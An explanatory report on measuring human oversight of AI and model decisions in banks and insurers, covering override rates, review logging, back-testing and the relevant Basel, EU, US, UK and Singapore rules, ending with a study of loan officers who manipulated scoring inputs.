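# Measuring human oversight of AI decisions in financial firms: intervention speed, override rates and back-tests

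## What human oversight of an AI decision is, and what can be measured

Human oversight of an AI decision means that people watch what an AI system decides or proposes, judge it, and change or stop it when they think it is wrong. Banks, insurers and trading firms rely on this oversight wherever software scores loan applicants, blocks card payments, raises alerts about customers, assesses insurance claims or sends orders to a market. Measuring it means finding out whether people make a difference, by checking how quickly they step in, how often they override the system, and whether later events show they were right.

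The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the UK conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI. A summary by the technology trade body techUK, *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), reported that 55% of those firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Ahead of the next survey's publication, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reported that it had found 86% of firms using AI.

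*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives a workable definition of oversight, which requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. The briefing is by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS adds that putting a person into the process does not by itself produce better outcomes. A firm therefore needs to measure more than the number of its reviewers.

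### Where a person can act

The AI recommendation is the decision a system proposes, or would carry out if nobody changed it. The reviewer is the person assigned to accept, change or stop it. How much a reviewer can do depends heavily on the product.

When someone applies for a loan, a credit-scoring model condenses what the lender knows about the applicant into a number, and the lender extends credit only if that score is at or above a cut-off it has set. This account comes from *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, though the text is dated March 2007), part of a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. Comparing the score with the cut-off gives a recommendation, but an underwriter can still read the file and decide otherwise before the lender pays out any money.

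A card payment leaves no time for a person to review it first. The fraud model scores the payment while the customer is at the till, and the system automatically blocks it or lets it through. A person gets involved afterwards, to call the customer, lift the block or try to recover the money.

When software flags a series of transfers as possible money laundering, an analyst investigates the alert, often over hours or days, and then either closes it or escalates it for a possible report to the authorities. The analyst has time to think but doesn't see suspicious transfers that the software failed to flag.

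When a model proposes paying, reducing or refusing an insurance claim, a claims handler can check the proposal against the documents before the insurer replies to the customer. But a trading algorithm can send orders far faster than anyone could read them, so nobody reviews them individually. Instead, the trader in charge monitors the orders as a whole and the positions they build up, and can stop them.

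A loan underwriter or a claims handler can prevent a bad decision, while a fraud analyst or a trader mostly limits the damage from one. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures to prevent failures, taken before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for governance or review after the fact. In their terms, the underwriter exercises control, and an auditor who rereads last month's refusals performs oversight. They acknowledge that the label depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A production line with a human inspector can count as one system that includes a person, or as a machine with a separate check on its output. Using "oversight" for both does not impair measurement as long as the firm records when the person acted.

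### The forms of oversight

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) names the common arrangements for human oversight. It is a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The board issued the final guidance on 15 October 2026, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

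**Human-in-the-loop** means that a person approves every decision the AI makes. The Financial Stability Board suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. This arrangement is the easiest to measure because every case can leave a record of the AI's recommendation, the human's decision and the review time (how long the reviewer spent on the case before deciding). But the approval can easily be a formality, whether or not anyone intends that, and the log can still look flawless. Manheim and Homewood describe processes in which a person's job is to approve a result the computer has already settled, and they call the effect a "veneer" of human oversight on what is really an automated process.

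**Human-on-the-loop** means that a person steps in periodically, or only where necessary. The system runs by itself and passes a case to a human when, for instance, its confidence score is low. Oversight then depends partly on the system escalating the right cases, but the EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the belief that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. A system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway if nobody built it a way to defer. Any count of interventions under this arrangement covers only the cases that the system escalated or a person happened to spot, and largely misses the mistakes the system made with high confidence.

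A **kill switch** lets a person halt or constrain the system as a whole. The Financial Stability Board gives disabling algorithmic trading as an example of a complete shutdown, but the term also covers a gradual move from autonomous to human operation. A firm may go a long time without using a kill switch, so frequency of use is a nearly useless measure. The measure that matters is intervention time, which runs from the start of the fault to the moment the human action takes effect. This includes any delay before someone notices the fault and any delay between pressing the button and the system responding.

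Firms can combine these forms of oversight. A trading desk might have a person on the loop during the day and a kill switch for emergencies. The draft also lists contestability, a customer's ability to appeal against an AI-enabled decision such as a loan refusal. Complaints departments tend to handle appeals, so discussions of oversight tend to omit them. They seem worth including, since a successful appeal is evidence of an error the reviewer missed.

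### Overrides, and one lender's month

An intervention is any human act that changes or stops what an AI system does. The smallest kind is an override, in which a reviewer decides a single case differently from the AI recommendation. Credit scoring has the most developed vocabulary for overrides and classifies them by direction.

A low-side override approves an applicant whom the model scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override declines one scored above it. The names confuse people because "low" and "high" describe where the score lay, not how strict the reviewer was. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, from the compliance vendor Asurity, describes a low-side override as treating the applicant better than the algorithm proposed and a high-side override as treating the applicant worse.

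In one month, a hypothetical lender's model scores 10,000 applications and recommends approving 7,000 and declining 3,000. Reviewers approve 150 of the recommended declines (low-side overrides) and decline 140 of the recommended approvals (high-side overrides).

| | Lender approves | Lender declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | 6,860 | 140 | 7,000 |
| Model recommends decline | 150 | 2,850 | 3,000 |
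| Total | 7,010 | 2,990 | 10,000 |

The reviewers changed the model's decision for 290 people, but total approvals rose only from the 7,000 the model proposed to 7,010. The reviewers changed 150 declines to approvals and 140 approvals to declines, so the two kinds of override nearly cancelled out in the total. This is a good reason never to net them off.

Asurity also counts a change in the interest rate or fees as an override, so a tally of approvals and declines would miss cases where a reviewer approves a loan but raises the price the algorithm set. The FDIC notes that some banks set a band of scores within which applicants go to a person for additional judgement. If the model proposes no outcome inside the band, the reviewer's decisions there are not overrides, and counting them in the table would make reviewers look more or less independent than they are. The invented lender has no such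 band.

### Four questions a measure can answer

A measure of oversight can address who may intervene, how often and how fast they do, whether they were right, or whether the outcome improved. A good answer to one of these questions leaves much of the next unanswered, for a different reason each time.

A firm can establish who has the authority to intervene from documents such as job descriptions, system permissions and lists of who can switch the system off. Sometimes these are enough to show that oversight is inadequate. The EDPS recalls that when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise UK school grades in 2020, its External Advisory Group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found firms that had deployed AI tools before setting up governance, so they had no clear route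 for escalating risks when they emerged. Where someone does have authority, the documents show only that they could act. The EDPS gives two reasons why a reviewer might not, neither of which such documents record: fear of the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right, and a sense of being unqualified to challenge it.

A firm needs logs to learn how often and how fast people intervene, but the same override count can have opposite explanations. If the lender's reviewers had made 3 overrides in the month instead of 290, the model might be excellent, or the reviewers might have stopped reading. The second explanation would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI suggestions. Their accuracy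 dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Loan officers may behave differently, but the study shows that distinguishing a good model from inattentive reviewers requires knowing the right answer independently of both, which an override count doesn't provide.

High override counts are also hard to interpret. The FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off score, though it allows for a temporary rise while staff learn to trust a new system. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* describes frequent overrides as a sign of a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own credit policies, but adds that overrides can widen access to credit. Any of these interpretations could apply to the same bank. Review speed is similarly ambiguous, since a reviewer who takes twenty seconds may be very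 experienced or may not have read the file.

A back-test compares past decisions with later events to check whether the reviewers were right. The term comes from model testing, where the FDIC uses it for comparing a model's forecasts with actual outcomes over a period that was not used to build the model. A firm can test its reviewers the same way. On benchmarking, where a bank compares its model with an alternative prediction, the FDIC says that a difference between the two does not necessarily mean the model is in error. A reviewer's opinion is also an alternative prediction, so an override shows only that the reviewer disagreed with the model until the firm compares the decision with what happened later.

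For the lender, this test is slow and partly impossible. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months. On that horizon, the 150 low-side overrides would take two years to judge. The 140 high-side overrides have missing outcomes, because the lender made no loans and so there are no repayment records. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, and most of the failures, if there are many, probably lie among the 9,710 recommendations that the reviewers let stand. A team could therefore be right in all 290 overrides and still have missed most of the failures.

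Oversight can also be measured by whether it improved the outcome, which correct decisions do not guarantee. Suppose reviewers make ten low-side overrides, approving loans the model would have declined. Nine borrowers repay and earn the lender $200 each, while one defaults and costs it $5,000. The reviewers were right nine times out of ten, but the lender is $3,200 worse off than if it had followed the model, even before paying them. Similarly, a trader may be right to shut down a faulty algorithm but do so ten minutes after it has lost the money. The EDPS reserves the word "effective" for oversight with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, so neither example would count as effective.

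Conversely, a fall in the lender's defaults next year would not show that its reviewers helped, because the economy or the model may have improved. To credit the reviewers, the firm must estimate what would have happened without their interventions, and the FDIC warns that heavy overriding jeopardises management's ability to measure how well the scoring system works. The firm must also specify which outcome it means, because a lender that measured only defaults would count overrides that cut credit losses as a success even if they fell unevenly on different groups of applicants. The San Francisco Fed cautions that the nature and use of overrides could result in unlawful discrimination.

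## What financial rules and supervisors ask firms to measure

Most financial rules on human oversight deal with who may intervene. Fewer call for firms to count overrides, and the only long-standing duty to check whether overrides were right applies to banks' credit ratings. None of the main rules sets an override rate that every firm must meet, though EU trading rules set a time limit for alerts.

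### Credit ratings

Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval can use its own estimates of credit risk to calculate how much capital it must hold. The bank sorts borrowers into grades and gives each grade a probability of default, the share of borrowers in that grade it expects to default within a year. A safer grade generally means less capital, so an employee who overrides a borrower's rating to improve it also makes the bank look better capitalised. This gives supervisors a reason, largely unrelated to AI, to care about overrides.

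The global standard for these banks is the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (2023). For ratings based on expert judgement, a bank must set out when its officers may override the result, by how much, and which officers may do so. For model-based ratings, it must monitor cases where a person changed the rating, left out a variable or altered an input, and it must name the staff who approve such changes. The requirement most relevant to measuring oversight is that "Banks must identify overrides and separately track their performance."

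An override in this setting is a changed rating or a changed input, which is broader than a reversed approval or refusal. If only changed outputs counted, an analyst who dislikes a company's rating could edit the revenue figure that feeds the model, and the edit would not count as an override. The broader meaning also makes overrides easier to test, because the bank often lends to the company whatever its final rating and can see later whether the company defaulted.

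The word "separately" also matters, because a grade's overall default rate can hide a much higher rate among overridden borrowers. Suppose a grade contains 2,000 borrowers, 50 of whom analysts moved there by override. In the following year, 5 of those 50 default, along with 20 of the other 1,950. The overall default rate is 1.25%, which might look healthy, but the rate is 10% for the overridden borrowers and about 1% for the rest.

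The Basel Committee also tells banks to aim human review at errors that stem from known weaknesses in the model. For loans to companies, governments and other banks, whoever completes or approves a rating must not stand to benefit directly from the loan. The bank must keep each such borrower's rating history, including the dates, the method, the key data and the person or model responsible, and it must record later defaults. These records provide most of the data needed for a back-test, but they are not expressly required to include the model's rating before someone changed it. A bank that has kept the old model could recompute that rating from the stored data.

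The override paragraph sets no maximum override rate or minimum performance threshold, and it does not specify what the bank should compare the overridden ratings with.

Article 172(3) of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to document each override and the staff responsible, and to analyse how the overridden exposures performed. This analysis must also cover the exposures that "a particular person" overrode, for all the staff responsible. The article is quoted on a question-and-answer page of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed guidance for EU banks.

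Article 172(3) therefore requires banks to check directly whether each reviewer's overrides turned out well, but this is hard to judge from few cases. If an analyst moves 12 companies into a grade with a 2% probability of default, the bank should expect 0.24 defaults in a year. Even if the analyst judged all 12 correctly, there is roughly a one in five chance of at least one default, assuming defaults are independent. A single default would give the analyst an 8% default rate, four times what the grade implies, but would be very weak evidence of poor judgment. A bank can comply with the article every year and still learn almost nothing about most of its individual analysts.

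The EBA explained how banks should carry out the duty in its 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk and losses. Banks should record each override's size, reason and date, and who made and approved it. Where possible, staff should choose the reason from a fixed list. Banks should set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and act when they exceed it. They should also monitor the rate in each segment for which they calibrate the model separately, so that the average doesn't hide a high rate in one part of the portfolio.

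This is the closest any of these rules comes to a numerical standard, and the bank chooses the number. Because there is no minimum, a team that approved every rating without reading the file would pass with an override rate of zero.

The EBA also says banks should limit how far staff may lower a risk estimate, but should not limit how far they may raise it. This makes sense for a supervisor worried about undercapitalised banks, but less sense as a test of judgement, since a reviewer who needlessly downgrades sound companies is also wrong, and those companies may pay more for credit.

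Under the guidelines, banks should regularly assess how well the model predicts before and after people override its outputs, a test that can catch errors in both directions. If the overrides significantly reduce the model's predictive power, the bank should correct how staff use them.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 companies a 4% probability of default, and reviewers move all of them to a grade with 2%. This lowers the expected number of defaults from 40 to 20. If 25 companies default, the reviewers were much closer than the model but still too optimistic. If the same gap appeared year after year, the bank would be holding too little capital, and its supervisor could object even though the overrides had improved the predictions.

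A bank asked the EBA whether it could leave overrides out when calibrating a new model, because its analysts had not yet used the model and any simulated overrides would be guesswork. The EBA replied that calibration should generally use the grades borrowers actually had after overrides. Where the old grades are missing or no longer fit, the bank should treat this as a deficiency, adjust for it as far as possible and add a margin of conservatism (an allowance for uncertainty in its risk estimates). Poor override records can therefore raise a bank's capital requirements, which gives it a stronger incentive to keep good ones than most AI guidance does.

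These duties apply only to banks permitted to use their own ratings to calculate capital. A consumer lender without that permission, an insurer or a payments firm could use a very similar model without being subject to these duties.

### US guidance on model risk

For fifteen years American banks had broader guidance, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. The guidance covered models of all kinds and described overrides as cases where users ignore, alter or reverse a model's output based on their own judgement. Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to track and analyse how the overrides performed.

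The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, also said that a model probably needed revising or rebuilding if its override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on its results. Reviewers who consistently improve on a model have information that it lacks and perhaps could use. SR 11-7 didn't specify what rate counted as "high", and it gave no comparable guidance on very low rates.

The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, has sections on model use, validation, monitoring and governance, but none of them mentions overrides. The closest passage is about outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with real events. The agencies note that when a model's design relies substantially on expert judgement, this analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgement. This applies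 to judgement built into the model, not to a loan officer's decision to reject the model's answer.

The new text also has less legal force. It creates no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. They may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. They expect the text to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

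The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with some independence. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to determine the controls through its own governance. Other AI models remain within scope. A machine-learning credit score would normally fall under the guidance, while an AI agent that gathers an applicant's documents and proposes a decision would not, even if both gave the same loan officer the same recommendation to check.

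The agencies withdrew other guidance along with SR 11-7, including the 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). KPMG reports in a regulatory alert on the change that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so more specific expectations may follow.

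American banks can still measure their overrides, and those that built reports under the 2011 guidance can keep producing them. But the clearest general instruction to test whether overrides worked is gone, and the replacement guidance doesn't cover AI systems that banks are now starting to use.

### AI guidance from the Financial Stability Board, Singapore and the UK

The Financial Stability Board goes into more detail about reviewers than the new American guidance does. Under Sound Practice 10 of its June 2026 consultation draft, human oversight is meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer who fears blame for a wrong override may have the ability and authority to intervene but lack the incentive.

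The draft describes how firms could track when people override the AI, analyse the patterns, and use what they learn to improve both the system and the oversight process. Firms could also assess whether overseers are effective. To counter automation bias, they could include the quality of oversight decisions in staff performance measures, so that staff are rewarded for careful review.

Each of these depends on knowing which decisions were good, and the draft does not specify how to find out. This could cause trouble if a firm feeds overrides back into its AI system too soon. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject a certain kind of insurance claim and the firm retrains the model on their decisions. The model will learn to reject those claims too, the override rate will fall, and the firm may conclude that its people and its model have both improved.

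For AI agents, the Financial Stability Board's draft suggests investigating when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping, and when people's overrides suggest that agents are persistently doing the wrong thing. The European maximum does not catch suspiciously low override rates, but the board's approach would make them a reason to investigate. The draft does not say how low is suspicious, so each firm has to decide that itself, preferably before seeing the figures. The board recommends setting thresholds in advance where possible when testing an AI system's own performance, and the same reasoning applies to the system's reviewers.

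The draft also says firms should assign monitoring of a deployed system to staff who did not design or develop it, and should document who is responsible at each stage of the system's life. For agents that handle money, it suggests an audit trail of the agent's transactions, and human approval or dual authorisation above a value that the firm again chooses.

These practices are optional. The Financial Stability Board describes them as a menu and says they are not meant to create an international standard. It also expects smaller firms, and firms with less risky uses, to apply only what is relevant. A supervisor can draw on the practices when questioning a bank, but a bank that has never calculated an override rate would not have broken a rule by ignoring them.

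The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks, insurers and securities firms, took a similar approach in the AI risk management guidelines it proposed in November 2025. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and judge the importance of each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to that importance throughout the system's life. To judge its reliance on an AI system, a firm needs some idea of how often people depart from the system's recommendations, but MAS did not propose a target override rate.

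The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, covers overrides in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models for capital. It classes overrides as post-model adjustments, along with the overlays that managers add to a model's results when they think it has missed something. Banks need a consistent process for making these adjustments, with documented reasons, proper approval and independent review. They should also plan to fix the model weakness that made each adjustment necessary.

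That works well for a large adjustment to a whole portfolio, such as adding 10% to expected losses before a recession. It works less well for hundreds of small decisions by individual underwriters. Even if each decision has a sensible documented reason, the bank may not know whether the underwriters as a group do better than the model. SS1/23 doesn't set an override rate either.

### The EU AI Act

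The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Systems that price life and health insurance for individuals are also high-risk. Systems that rate companies are not in this category, so the Act and the Basel rules cover rather different parts of a bank.

Article 14 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.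 A bank that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties.

The two articles cover in some detail who may intervene and whether they have the means to do so, but they do not require the bank to calculate how often its staff override the score or to check whether those overrides were right.

Article 26 requires firms to monitor how the system operates, but a bank can satisfy that duty by following the governance rules in existing financial services law. It also requires users to keep the logs the system generates for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The six-month minimum is one of the few numbers in this subject, but it is a poor guide to how long firms should keep logs for testing overrides. If a lender judges borrowers over 24 months but deletes its logs after six, it will lose them long before it learns who repaid. The system's logs may also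 lack the reviewer's final decision if the reviewer records it in different software.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list.

### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Under data protection law, a low override rate can have legal consequences. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan can count as such a decision. Firms may make these decisions only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. In those cases, the customer can demand human intervention, give their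 own view and contest the result.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an employee's approval does not take a decision outside Article 22 if the employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence over it. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score could be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap,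 because the lender would often be unable to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would owe the customer nothing under Article 22.

The court did not say what share of decisions must follow the score before a lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. An acceptance rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers leave unchanged) is therefore relevant evidence, but it depends on which recommendations the lender counts. In the previous section's invented example, reviewers accepted 9,710 of the month's 10,000 recommendations, or 97%. The applicants most likely to complain are among the 3,000 whom the model recommended declining, and reviewers upheld 2,850 of those recommendations, or 95%. If reviewers had approved 3 of those applicants instead of 150, the rate would be 99.9%, and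 the lender would find it considerably harder to argue that human review made any difference to people with low scores.

In its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises firms to analyse how many times reviewers accepted or rejected the AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A firm with a high acceptance rate therefore needs records of how its reviewers assessed the output.

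That guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and when judging this, firms must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also lets firms fully automate more kinds of decision, as long as they tell the customer and offer a way to challenge the outcome. A UK lender therefore faces less legal risk than an EU one if its reviewers have no meaningful influence on decisions, but it still has to know whether they do.

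These measures are easy to misuse. A lender worried about its acceptance rate could tell reviewers to reverse one refusal in every ten. Human involvement would appear to increase, but some applicants would get loans they could not repay. The test under data protection law is whether a person really took part in the decision, not whether that person was right, so a firm that measured only what this law makes relevant could become more compliant while its decisions got worse.

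| Rule or guidance | Who may intervene | How often they do | Whether they were right | Number set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, credit ratings | Yes | Banks must monitor overrides | Yes, tracked separately | None |
| EU Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172(3) | Yes | Banks must document each override | Yes, including by responsible person | None |
| EBA guidelines, 2017 | Yes | Yes, by model and segment | Yes, model tested before and after overrides | Maximum override rate, chosen by the bank |
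| SR 11-7, 2011 (withdrawn) | General roles only | Yes | Yes | None |
| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, 2026 | General roles only | No mention of overrides | Only whether the model was right | None for overrides |
| Financial Stability Board, June 2026 draft (optional) | Yes | Suggests tracking, and investigating rubber-stamping | Suggests assessing reviewers, without a method | None |
| MAS, November 2025 proposal | Yes, in proportion to risk | No set rate | No set test | None |
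| PRA, SS1/23 | Yes | No set rate | Independent review of adjustments | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | No | No | Logs kept for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22, and the SCHUFA judgment | Yes, and whether they have real influence | Acceptance rate can serve as evidence | No | None |
| ICO guidance | Yes, and whether they have real influence | Yes, acceptances and rejections | No, but reviewers must show genuine assessment | None |

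## Recording overrides and reading the override rate

To judge an override two years later, a firm has to know what the AI recommended, what the reviewer knew at the time and how the case turned out. Software that processes loans or claims may not keep all of this, since it only needs the final decision to pay out the money. The firm therefore has to decide what to record before the first case arrives, because much of this information can't be reconstructed afterwards.

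### What to log

| What to record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Model version and cut-off | Another version might have scored the same applicant differently |
| Inputs at every scoring attempt | They show whether someone changed the data instead of the decision |
| AI recommendation and confidence | Overriding a score 2 points from the cut-off is a milder disagreement than overriding one 80 points away |
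| What the reviewer saw | A reviewer could not have acted on a document that was missing from the screen |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | The firm can check the reason against the file |
| Timestamps | They give the review time and the order of events |
| Later outcome and its date | Without an outcome, the firm can count overrides but not judge them |

Each entry should stay fixed once the reviewer saves the decision. If a later update changes the applicant's recorded income, rerunning the model may produce a recommendation the reviewer never saw.

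When firms record an override, they are probably most likely to leave out what the reviewer saw. A reviewer might, for example, approve a low-scoring applicant who then repays. If the reviewer had seen a new employment contract that the model lacked, the lender might improve the model by giving it employment data. If the reviewer and the model had the same facts, the reviewer either weighed them better or was lucky. The lender can't distinguish these cases unless it recorded what the reviewer saw.

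FDIC examiners check whether a bank's managers review override reports and adequately track how overrides perform. They also try to determine whether overrides have affected the quality of the bank's loans, which is hard if the bank's records don't show how the loans performed after the decision.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance on model risk had left out. The framework creates no new requirements, but *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises banks that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective. To establish whether an AI agent stayed within its authority, a bank may also need a statement of the agent's purpose and a record of its activity. A credit-scoring model produces one recommendation per applicant, but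 an agent might take forty steps before proposing anything, and a reviewer who sees only the proposal has not checked those steps.

### Reasons for overriding and for agreeing

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), examination guidance withdrawn in April 2026, sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule management set for certain applications. An informational override relies on facts the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank, and an intuitive override relies on "gut feeling". The OCC expected banks to count each kind and measure how well it performed. These categories are still a useful starting point because they separate out policy overrides, which reveal almost nothing about the reviewer's judgement since the reviewer was following a different rule from the model's.

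Firms often ask for reasons only when reviewers disagree. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) describes a typical process for rating companies in which credit experts must record their reasons for rejecting the model's rating but not for accepting it. This makes agreeing easier, because a tired reviewer with a doubtful case can accept the recommendation with one click instead of writing a paragraph that a manager may later question. It also leaves the firm with no evidence about most of its decisions. The OCC warns in its new framework that a person who just clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), and a firm that doesn't log reasons for agreement can't use the log to show that its reviewers did more than that.

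A useful reason for agreeing names something the reviewer checked and a second person can verify, such as "payslip matches stated income". "Agree with model" only repeats the decision already recorded. But if the invented lender's reviewers spent 30 seconds explaining each of their 9,710 agreements, they would need about 81 extra hours a month. Human review can already be expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a software vendor's technology officer, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. A quicker method is to ask for a reason in a random 5% of agreements, and only after the reviewer has saved the decision. Reviewers then can't predict which cases they will have to explain, and the lender's extra work falls to about four hours a month.

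A firm can learn more by having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. Suppose the reviewers' first view differs from the AI's recommendation in 100 of 1,000 applications. After seeing the recommendation, they switch to it in 80 of those cases and keep their own view in 20. An ordinary log would show only the 20 overrides, a rate of 2%. A log that included first views would also show that reviewers initially disagreed with the AI 10% of the time and gave way in four out of five of those cases.

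The reviewers may have been sensible to defer to the AI. If it was right in 70 of those 80 cases, its advice improved the decisions. But if it was right in only 20, the reviewers abandoned 60 correct judgements, which would be strong evidence of automation bias. An ordinary log would not show the abandoned judgements, because it would record the reviewer and the AI as agreeing.

Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's answer slows them down, and some may enter a careless view because they know the answer is coming. Doing this for only a random sample of cases limits the delay. The firm must also hide indirect clues to the AI's answer, such as a pre-filled interest rate or a queue labelled "likely declines". A money-laundering alert is itself the AI's view, so reviewers can give an independent first opinion only if the firm mixes in transfers that the software did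 not flag.

### Overrides that escape the log

A reviewer who also enters the data may be able to change the model's recommendation without logging an override, by altering an input, scoring the case again and accepting the new result. The Basel Committee's definition of an override includes altered inputs, but a log that keeps only the final score will show that the reviewer accepted the recommendation.

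Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 loan officers handled at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only recorded data such as income, debts and an outside credit score. Its software automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off, and loan officers could not override it, so the official override rate was zero.

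Officers could, however, change the inputs and request a new rating. They ran 442,255 scoring trials, an average of 1.83 per application. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application, but one rarely used risk management system stored them all. Officers generally did not know that the earlier trials were stored. They had a motive to retry because their bonus, which could reach 25% of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid.

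In January 2009 the bank became more cautious and moved the cut-off from 14 to 11, without lowering its officers' targets. An applicant rated 12 would have passed in December but failed in January. Among applicants whose first rating was 12, the average number of trials rose from 1.93 to 2.76, while it barely changed among those rated 1 to 10, who passed under both cut-offs. Careless data entry does not easily explain the extra trials, since there is no obvious reason for typing errors to increase only among applicants who had just become ineligible.

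One officer's trials on 4 May 2009 show how this worked. The officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, so the system rejected it. The officer raised the income to €1,950, which made no difference, then cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. The officer then rejected the application manually and entered debts of €19,000, but the rating went back to 12. Finally, the officer restored the €10,000 figure and booked the loan. This took 13 minutes, and the official record would have shown only an applicant with €10,000 of debts who passed.

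Most retries may have been less blatant, and some surely corrected honest mistakes. To separate corrections from manipulation, Berg and colleagues looked at defaults in the first 12 months. Before the cut-off changed, loans at rating 14, which only just passed, had a default rate of 12.15% if they had gone through more than two trials and 7.09% if they had gone through one or two. After the change, the rates at rating 11 were 10.11% and 7.83%. The gap was significant only at the cut-off, where a small change to the inputs could turn a rejection into an approval.

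Honest corrections should also have made the ratings more accurate. But while an applicant's first rating predicted default, the change between the first and last ratings added no useful information. Default rates were higher when officers retried quickly and when they reduced the applicant's recorded debts or costs. An officer can reduce these by leaving something out, whereas adding income or assets would require documents. None of this proves manipulation in a particular case, but manipulation explains the overall pattern much better than honest corrections do.

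The study's figures also give a rough estimate of the hidden override rate. About 35,400 applications failed on their first trial, and 15.8% of these, or roughly 5,600, passed on their last. Not all of them became loans, and some passed because of honest corrections. Still, at a bank with an official override rate of zero, officers may have reversed up to 16% of the system's initial rejections.

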